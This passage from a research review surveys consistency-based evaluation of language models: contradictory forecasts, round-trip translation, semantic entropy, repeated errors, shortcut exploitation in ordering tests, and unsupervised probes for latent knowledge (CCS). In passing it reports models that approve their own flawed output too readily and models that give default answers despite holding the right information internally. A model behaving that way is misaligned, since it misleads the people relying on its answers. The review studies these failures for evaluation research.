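| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
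| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences mean little, because a recommended move brings the end of the game closer and should make the evaluation slightly more certain. The boards without pawns were also artificial, and the test used the largest difference among several rotations and reflections of each board, which raises the measured rate of inconsistency. But the large differences are real mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

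Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the most inconsistency. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A low failure rate on random positions can therefore understate how many failures someone looking for weaknesses would find.

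They next asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events, and counted a "strong" violation when a score from 0 to 1 exceeded 0.2.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

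The third check uses quantities such as the men's 100-metre record, which can't get slower over time. The fourth uses the fact that P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), since each is the probability that A and B both happen.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complex checks could keep revealing failures as models improve, because GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule. That check had only 51 sets of questions, and GPT-4 improved by five sets. The high failure rates on Bayes' rule are partly due to the scoring. A discrepancy must exceed 0.2 to count as a strong violation of the negation rule, but the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the discrepancy, so anything over 0.04 counts.

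Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase check. Fluri and colleagues estimated this by asking the same question four times without rewording it.

They also tried to make the models more consistent. When they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase is only about five cases, which is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign that training a model to pass one check would help it pass the others.

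People may never agree on the right answer in a legal case, but they can agree that a longer criminal record shouldn't improve someone's chance of bail. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real suspects, along with versions that made each record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. The researchers think the rate was low because each case had only a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. The rule could still be a bad one, since a model that refused bail to everybody would never make this error.

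### Do contradictory forecasts turn out worse?

A contradiction proves that a forecaster has made a mistake, but the mistake may hardly affect its other forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested whether forecasters that contradict themselves more are also less accurate. They used questions about events in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended, and ran ten consistency checks on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Some questions came from forecasting websites, and a language model wrote others from news articles.

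The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that forecasters with more violations tended to be less accurate.

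| Measure | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check on two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional check on three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ordinary benchmark in the last row is a useful comparison, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The ten checks together predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than that benchmark did. The conditional checks predicted accuracy much better on both sets of questions, so their success is unlikely to be a fluke of choosing the best of ten. The paraphrase check, the one that tests semantic consistency, was a much weaker predictor.

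The conditional check on two events requires that P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(A and B). If a model gives A a 40% chance, and B a 50% chance if A happens, it should give both together a 20% chance. This check may work better partly because a model can't pass it by evasively answering 50% to everything. As Paleka and colleagues point out, such a model passes the negation and paraphrase checks. But it fails the conditional one, because it should give both events together a 25% chance.

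They tested few forecasters and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, so the exact correlations could change a lot with other models. On the website questions, o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks, though the threshold is strict enough that forecasts of 50% and 60% for the same event count as a failure.

Even if contradictions go with bad forecasts, removing them may not improve a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent with each other. The system became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

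The adjustment guarantees a better total score for the pair of forecasts, but it can worsen the forecast for the question that matters. In the election example, it changes the forecasts from 50% and 70% to about 40% and 60%. Whoever wins, the new pair has a better total score under the logarithmic rule. But if the candidate wins, the forecast for the original question has got worse, from 50% to 40%, and all the improvement is in the forecast for the opposite question, which nobody had asked about.

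When a question won't be resolved for years, a consistency check may still be the best test available. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. Testers can use them to compare forecasters years before they can compute a Brier score.

### Round trips

Another way to do without an answer key is to have a model change something and then change it back. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had models translate English news paragraphs of about 400 words into another language and back. The model took each paragraph on three separate round trips, typically through French, German and Spanish. It repeated this with each of the three results, and then with each of the nine that followed, producing 27 paragraphs that had been through three round trips. The score is the average embedding similarity between these and the original, over ten starting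 paragraphs.

GPT-4o-mini scored 98.0 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 scored 97.2, compared with 67.5 for LLaMA-3.1 8B. Repeating the round-trip translation makes small losses easier to see. Between the first trip and the third, LLaMA-3.1 8B's score fell by 24.6% and the large Qwen model's fell by 1.9%. In one severe case, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model translated a paragraph of about 290 tokens into French and back, and the result was only about 40 tokens long.

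Hong and colleagues compared their scores with results from the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems. For six models translating between Czech and Ukrainian, the correlation is almost perfect, but this is mostly due to Phi-3-Medium, which scored 44.9 while every other model scored at least 95.9. Without it, the correlation with WMT's automatic ranking is still about 0.87. That is a good result for a method that uses no reference translations, though it is based on only five models.

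The scores also depend on the starting text. LLaMA-3.1 70B scored 71.9 on paragraphs written by the largest Qwen model and 30.8 on paragraphs written by a smaller one. On the second set, it did worse than the 8B version of LLaMA, which it had beaten on the first. Hong and colleagues describe the rankings from the two sets as similar, which is true of the Qwen models but not of the two LLaMA models.

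A round-trip translation test compares only the original text with the final text. A model that returned the English text unchanged instead of translating it would get a perfect score. So would one that mistranslated a word and then reversed the mistake when translating back.

The same applies to the other task Hong and colleagues tried, in which a model rewrites a program to use a different method and then restores the original. They ran the programs on 20 inputs and compared the outputs, so a program that was wrong from the start could keep its errors and still score well. LLaMA-3.1 70B ranked second of eight models on this task but second to last in translation, so a model's consistency on one kind of transformation is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

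### Measuring disagreement between sampled answers

Forecasts and translations suit these checks because we know how the outputs should be related. For an ordinary factual question, a tester can ask it several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model might give a different one if asked again.

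Their method has three steps. They sample ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. They then group the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The full version calculates p from the probabilities the model gave to the answers. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, which works about as well and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

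Suppose a model is asked ten times where Adriaan Pauw was born. Six answers say Amsterdam in various wordings, three say Haarlem and one says Rotterdam. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If a model's ten answers to a question all meant Amsterdam, their entropy would be 0, and if they all named different cities, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten differently worded sentences that all name Amsterdam would also have an entropy of 2.30, and the model would seem to have no idea of the answer.

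PC@k, the share of answers in the largest group, is 0.6 in this example and would still be 0.6 if the other four answers were all Haarlem. Semantic entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.67, because the answers would be split between two cities instead of three.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts errors, using six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

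Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four, but it still ranked about one pair in five wrongly. Some of those failures involve errors that a model repeats every time, which have an entropy of 0 and so can't be distinguished from knowledge by this measure. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method isn't meant to catch these errors.

Other failures come from how answers are grouped. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the year doesn't imply the date, so the answers went into separate groups and the model appeared uncertain. Whether the missing day and month matter depends on why someone is asking.

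The questions were also harder than usual because Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages containing the answers that come with several of the sets. With those passages, the models would have made too few mistakes to study. The models date from 2023, and asking a model whether its answer was true seemed to score better with larger models, so the advantage of semantic entropy may be smaller for today's models.

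The method can also check longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. If the new answers disagreed with each other or with the claim, the claim was suspect. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, but it required many more calls to the model.

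*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains why disagreement among a model's answers to the same question is a sign of error. Training rewards a model for answering fluently, even when it lacks the information to answer correctly. Without a stable answer to draw on, it gives a different one each time.

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy from repeated answers to the same question. They suggest adding rewordings, which could catch some errors that repetition misses, because answers to different wordings disagree more often than repeated answers to the same wording. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, had already calculated a similar entropy over answers to paraphrases. On 100 questions, it correlated at 0.83 with people's judgements of whether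 the answers were consistent, compared with 0.26 for a measure of shared words.

### Does consistency predict anything beyond accuracy?

Raj and colleagues nevertheless concluded that consistency and accuracy are unrelated, which seems to conflict with the success of semantic entropy. They had reached the same conclusion a year earlier in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022), which compared several measures of consistency with two measures of accuracy and found correlations between −0.25 and 0.11.

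Those figures come from a single model with 2.7 billion parameters. The accuracy scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so a right answer in unusual words could score badly. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A model that has learned one of these misconceptions will tend to repeat it, so we would expect many wrong answers to be consistent.

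The evidence in the 2023 paper is more mixed than its conclusion suggests. For the larger model, text-davinci-003, entropy had a correlation of 0.44 with one accuracy score and 0.11 with the other. The first is moderate, and about the same as the 0.41 correlation between the two accuracy scores. Entropy should fall as consistency rises, but the paper reports a positive correlation between entropy and human judgements of consistency, so it must have reversed the sign. The 0.44 therefore means that more consistent answers tended to be more accurate.

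A better argument for treating consistency and accuracy as separate is that a change can improve one without improving the other, as with the adjusted forecasts. In an experiment in the same paper, Raj and colleagues showed models several candidate answers and asked them to choose the best. With text-davinci-003, the share of matching answers to different wordings of a question rose from 53.9% to 88.9%, while accuracy barely changed. With StableVicuna-13B, one accuracy score rose from 43.1 to 63.4 and the other rose slightly, but the share of matching answers fell from 38.5% to 15.6%.

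In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (2023), Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues wrote paraphrases of factual questions by hand. They used the consistency of a model's answers, together with other signals, to predict whether it would answer correctly. Their predictions were significantly better than the baselines for five models. Because they combined several signals, the result doesn't show how much consistency contributed, but it suggests that consistency helps predict correctness on ordinary factual questions.

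Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, give figures showing when consistency is a good sign. They asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and called an answer steady if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table shows results for three models on MMLU-Redux and for a fourth on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. An unsteady answer counts as right if the correct option was the model's most common choice or tied for most common.

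| Model and temperature | Steady | Right when steady | Right when unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, 0.3 | 98% | 81% | about half |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 46% |
| BioMistral-7B, 0.3 | 75% | 34% | 46% |

Consistency was very informative for Llama-3 8B, whose consistent answers were right about twice as often as its others. It was almost useless for Llama-3.3 70B, which was consistent on nearly every question, including the 18% that it got wrong every time. This kind of check reveals less about a more consistent model, but raising the temperature can restore some of the signal. At a temperature of 1.0, Qwen-2.5 72B was inconsistent on 13% of questions, and these included a large share of its mistakes.

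BioMistral-7B was correct more often when its answers varied than when they stayed the same. Its accuracy was only 37% on questions with five options, so many of its consistent answers may reflect a tendency to choose certain options.

Pinhanez and colleagues report that accuracy on steady answers correlates with overall accuracy, at 0.70 on MMLU-Redux and 0.91 on MedQA at the lowest temperature. Both are measures of accuracy, so these correlations don't show whether steadier models are more accurate. Several results suggest that steadiness is a poor way to choose between models. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was steady on 99% of MMLU-Redux questions and right on 70%, while Qwen-2.5 72B was steady on 96% and right on 83%.

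None of this shows whether consistency adds anything beyond a model's accuracy. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tests this directly. Among ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the more self-consistent ones unexpectedly reproduced more known clinical mistakes.

The study measured self-consistency with twelve tests in which a model produces something and later judges it. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers it. The study also used a collection of realistic medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that a model's answer was wrong. For each model and medical concept, it compared self-consistency with the share of these mistakes that the model repeated, after adjusting for the model's accuracy on medical exam questions.

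The estimated coefficient for self-consistency was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a model that scored 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.533 and a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 2.16.

This link holds only when comparing different models. Between concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so a model's being more consistent about one concept than another doesn't help predict where it will make mistakes. The comparison between models includes only ten, which differ in many ways besides consistency. The link also weakened substantially when the analysis left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then evaluates it.

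One possible explanation is that some models approve too readily of whatever they have written. Such models would look consistent on many of the tests, but might also approve medical advice that leaves out a warning. The paper acknowledges that it couldn't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. Still, the result undermines the assumption that, of two models with similar benchmark scores, the more self-consistent one is the safer choice.

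### When no answer is right

A forecast is eventually right or wrong, but there may be no fact that could make a model's stated preference wrong, such as a preference for saving a painting over a library. If two stated preferences conflict, we therefore can't conclude that one of them must be mistaken.

Inconsistency can still be a defect. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these choices, and someone could exploit them. If the model holds A, it will pay a little to swap it for C, then pay again to swap C for B and B for A. It ends up with A again and less money. Paleka and colleagues mention such circular preferences as the decision-making counterpart of contradictory forecasts.

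Mazeika and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent with scale. This would be very important if it meant that larger models had something like stable values, but a tester has to rule out simpler explanations first. Chance alone produces a fair amount of coherence. If a model compared three options two at a time and chose at random each time, two of the eight possible results would be circular, so its choices would fit a ranking 75% of the time.

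A model can give perfectly coherent answers just by following a habit, such as always choosing the option named first. If the tester asks "A or B?", "A or C?" and "B or C?", the model will appear to prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, with no contradictions. If the second question is instead "C or A?", the same habit will make it appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is inconsistent. Asking about every pair in both orders exposes the habit, because the model then contradicts itself on every pair.

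Stated preferences can also change with the form of the question. The models that endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert" may have been agreeing with whatever statement they were given. If the questionnaire had made them choose between the two, the contradiction would have disappeared without any change in the models.

In the gambling experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, by contrast, three recent models valued a gamble almost identically across 37 rewordings. But the researchers suggest that the models simply calculated the expected payoff, which doesn't require a stable attitude to risk. Such a calculation can't settle a choice between the painting and the library, so that choice would be a harder test of whether a preference survives rewording.

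## Can a model be consistent without understanding?

A model is perfectly consistent on a paraphrase test if it gives the same answer to every wording of a question, whether or not that answer is right. On a test of 100 yes/no questions, 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers are perfectly consistent but only one is entirely correct, so consistency alone can't show that a model knows anything. Even answers that are both consistent and correct don't show that a model understands a rule or concept, because understanding includes being able to apply the rule or concept to new cases, which the model may not be able to do.

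A model can reach high agreement in at least five ways that involve little or no understanding.

| Source of agreement | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A default answer | "Yes" to every question | A balanced answer key and a correction for chance |
| A stable misconception | The same wrong city in every wording | An answer key, or a different model |
| A memorised fact | A recited definition of a haiku | New cases that the definition covers |
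| A shortcut | A cue that every version of the question contains | Removing the cue |
| Training for agreement | Practice at giving matching answers | Changes that the training didn't cover |

### Errors that survive repetition

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, which they checked by testing whether the answers implied each other. They called all other errors inconsistent.

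They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but they repeat a greater share of them when asked again, so anyone who checks this way can mistake those errors for knowledge.

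The definition includes some errors that are only fairly stable. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 samples will give that answer 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Tan and colleagues also repeated the same wording of each question, so some of these errors might disappear if the question were reworded.

They then tested how well several detectors could separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across four models and two datasets. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

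| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, so it follows almost directly that it misses errors the model repeats consistently. It can even do worse than chance, because a right answer that the model gives nine times out of ten gets a more doubtful score than a wrong one that it gives every time. The other detectors don't rely on disagreement, so the drop in their scores is more informative. Self-consistent errors are harder than other errors to distinguish from right answers,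 even in the model's hidden states.

A second model helps because different models seldom share these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But the Llama model is five times larger and probably knew many of the answers, so two models of equal ability might share more errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the errors come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they didn't test either explanation.

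### Block's machine

Memorisation can make a model both consistent and right. For a simple fact, such as Adriaan Pauw's birthplace, there may be little to understand beyond the fact itself. But the difference between memorising and understanding matters for a concept or a skill, and the philosopher Ned Block considered an extreme case of it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the view, which he drew from Alan Turing's test for thinking machines, that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly in conversation.

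Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. Each time the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and again prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the machine displays only the programmers' intelligence.

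Such a machine would pass any paraphrase test that fits into the hour, because the programmers would have written matching replies to every rewording. If Block is right, no pattern of answers, however consistent and correct, logically guarantees understanding, because understanding also depends on how the system produces the answers.

Many critics reply that nobody could build the machine. If a conversation has 5,000 words and only two sensible choices for each, the machine would have to store 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰⁵, conversations, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block anticipated this objection. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and an example can refute a definition without being physically possible.

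Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), made the size of the machine part of the test. If a machine passes in a long enough conversation and its memory is far too small to hold all the replies, it can't be using a lookup table and must produce them in some more general way. Other philosophers reply that they never thought behaviour was enough for a mind. They think a mind depends on how a system's internal states are organised, and a lookup table lacks the right organisation. This lets them keep their theory of mind, but it means they agree with Block about tests of behaviour.

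Testers can use Shieber's argument to work out when they can rule out memorisation. A thousand published questions in five wordings need only 5,000 stored answers, which a modern model can easily hold. A program that generates new questions guards against memorisation much better. Jiang and Zhai, for example, drew the people in their ordering test from about 2,500 first names, which gives roughly 10²⁷ possible orders for a list of eight people. No model can have memorised them all, but a model could still have learned a shortcut, because a shortcut takes up very little memory.

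### One rule at many sizes

Jiang and Zhai argue that competence concerns a whole family of problems that follow one rule, so a tester should vary a problem's size and wording while keeping the rule the same. They consider a model competent only if it correctly answers every equivalent version of every problem in the family. A test can show that a model fails this condition, but no finite number of correct answers can prove that a model meets it.

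They used lists of 4 to 1,024 people, doubling the length each time. A list of n people comes with n − 1 statements about neighbours. Each length had 200 pairs of equivalent problems, with each pair made up of an original and the reworded, reshuffled version described earlier. The six main models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

With four people, GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 people, it got 77.5% of the original versions and 68.5% of the equivalent ones right, but both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Independent errors would have given 53%. When GPT-4.1 got the original version right, it got the equivalent version right about 73% of the time, barely more than its overall rate of 68.5%. At this length, a correct answer was therefore little evidence that it had worked out that particular order.

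Qwen3.5-9B shows how a default answer can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Its agreement was high on lists of eight people but averaged no better than chance over all lengths. With eight people, its accuracy was only 58.5% on the original versions and 55.0% on the equivalent ones, and on short lists it said "yes" more than 90% of the time. In an earlier round of the study, it reached 97.8% agreement on lists of 16 people while getting only about half of the answers right.

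Even so, a probe that Jiang and Zhai trained on the model's hidden states could identify the right answer on short lists almost perfectly. Qwen3.5-9B seems to have had the information about the order but answered "yes" anyway, much like the small Qwen model that accepted every conclusion in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues. On lists of 256 people, a probe at one of the later layers did little better than chance on the equivalent versions, though the answer may still have been present in a form that this probe couldn't detect.

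Word choice also mattered, although the ordering rule is the same whichever words name the relation. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" 78% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

Jiang and Zhai also tested open models with invented words. Qwen3.5-27B was right about 87% of the time when one person was described as "more zorbic" than another. But with the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", no model's answers were noticeably more consistent than chance would predict, even though the prompt explained that the words were opposites. A person who understands ordering would probably handle both kinds of invented word. Jiang and Zhai don't conclude, however, that models can't learn unfamiliar relations.

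### Raising agreement by removing information

An experiment on a different model, Qwen3-8B, gives the clearest evidence that agreement can mislead. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Jiang and Zhai looked for heads that helped the model tell one ordering problem from another, then switched off four of them. This removed about 40% of the measured signal for the right answer, while switching off randomly chosen heads removed at most 3%.

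Agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original versions and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the equivalent ones. The share of pairs with both answers right therefore hardly changed, going from 52.5% to 52.0%, while the share with both wrong rose from 28.5% to 41.0% and accounted for all of the added agreement. With less information about the problem, the model gave its default answer more often, which made it look more consistent.

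### Shortcuts that rewording leaves intact

The ordering test has a shortcut, which Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. Every question compares the two people at the ends of the list, and each of them appears in only one statement. If the only statement about Amy is "Amy is in front of Bob", Amy must be at the front, and the answer follows without reading anything else. Changing the statement to "Bob is behind Amy" doesn't remove the shortcut. A model could therefore answer every version correctly, however long the list is, without connecting two statements, so correct answers don't show that it can reason through a chain. Wrong answers still show that it doesn't apply the rule reliably.

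An earlier version of the test accidentally included another shortcut. The prompt listed everyone's names in the order in which they stood, so a model could find the answer without using the statements. After fine-tuning on such prompts, Qwen3.5-9B was right at least 99.9% of the time on both the original and equivalent versions, with 99.9% agreement between them, on lists of up to 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to 62.3% on the original versions and 66.1% on the equivalent ones, only a few points better than before fine-tuning. The larger Qwen3.5-27B used the name order without this fine-tuning, scoring 90.5% with ordered names and 77.3% with shuffled ones.

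Jiang and Zhai present this episode as a success for their method, since a tester can expose a shortcut by changing the surface of a problem without knowing in advance what the shortcut is. But a consistency test can catch a shortcut only if one of its changes makes the shortcut fail. The fine-tuned model passed every comparison in which only the statements changed, and failed only when the list of names changed too.

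### What reasoning changes

Most of the failures on tests with up to 1,024 people disappear when a model can reason before it answers. Jiang and Zhai ran GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the percentages for its accuracy on the original and equivalent versions, separated by a slash, and for its agreement.

| Effort | Accuracy, 4–1,024 people | Agreement | Accuracy, 2,048 people | Agreement |
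|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 / 82.6 | 79.2 | 67.0 / 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Low | 97.7 / 96.9 | 96.0 | 64.5 / 53.0 | 82.5 |
| Medium | 99.4 / 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.0 / 61.5 | 68.5 |
| High | 99.9 / 99.4 | 99.4 | 94.0 / 65.0 | 67.0 |

GPT-4.1's poor results on long lists are therefore better evidence of what a model can do in a single step than of whether models can apply the rule. Few people could answer a question about 1,023 shuffled statements at a glance, either.

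With 2,048 people, the low-effort setting had by far the highest agreement but was a worse choice than high effort. The figures imply that both answers were right in about 50% of pairs and both wrong in about 33% at low effort, compared with 63% and 4% at high effort. The researchers also used a different method to rewrite the statements at this length, so the drop from 1,024 people may not be due to length alone.

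A model can also reach its token limit before it finishes reasoning. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers 99.9% of the time when it finished both versions of a problem. Counting unfinished pairs as disagreements lowers this to 75.4%.

### Searching for knowledge through consistency

The gap between consistency and knowledge can be described mathematically, a result that came from trying to use consistency to find knowledge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a model knows, even when its answers are unreliable, without using an answer key. They reasoned that because a statement and its negation can't both be true, truth has a structure that few other features inside a model would share.

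Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. The researchers put each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the hidden states. They subtracted the average state of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the added word itself would not dominate. A probe then turned the two states into numbers between 0 and 1, p⁺ and p⁻, meant to be the probabilities that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training the probe minimised

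loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and two values of 0.5 give 0.25. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

Over ten datasets and five models, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time, so CCS found something that usually matched the truth. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after correcting for bias towards one label, and probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

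But a probe that calls every true statement false and every false one true has the same loss as one that gets every statement right. To score their probes, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one. They also describe how one could in principle choose without labels, by using statements joined with "and".

### Why arbitrary features pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either p⁺ or p⁻ is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, although the probe's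 answer to every question is just h.

Their second theorem applies to any probe, including an imperfect one. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a question, so its verdict is "Yes". Subtracting both numbers from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the verdict to "No" but leaves the first term of the loss at 0.01. Reversing some verdicts this way and keeping others can produce any pattern of answers without changing the loss. The proof needs a slightly altered second term, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced to correct a bias in the original. But the result also holds for the original loss, because swapping the two numbers, to 0.2 and 0.9, reverses the verdict and leaves that loss the same.

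The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that the simple probes in CCS can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran experiments to see what happens in practice.

In one experiment, researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts that asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether a film review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs CCS learned to identify the added word perfectly. A probe that only detected "Banana" would have a high loss, because both versions of a question end in the same word and the probe would output 1 for both. The probes that identified the word must have combined it with the "positive" or "negative" before it.

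The other experiments used more natural distractions. When the prompt mentioned that a character called Alice thought a review was positive or negative, the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a task about the topics of short texts, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers on those texts but did well on the rest.

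Probes trained on correct labels still worked well in all of these experiments, so the models still had the information, but the consistency condition had failed to pick it out. Probes trained for consistency were less affected by Alice's opinion in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and followed it only after she repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe might represent only whether two words in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion.

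### Can a better condition find the truth?

One defence of CCS is that few features are likely to behave like truth, so researchers could find them all and check which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. They have not counted these features, so both sides are still arguing from plausibility.

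A technical remedy is to remove the distractions before probing. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups the examples by their most prominent features and normalises each group separately. In the film-review experiment, this would ideally put the "Banana" prompts in one group and the "Shed" prompts in another, removing the difference between them. It is less clear how this would help with a point of view that runs through the whole dataset, because there would be no separate groups to normalise.

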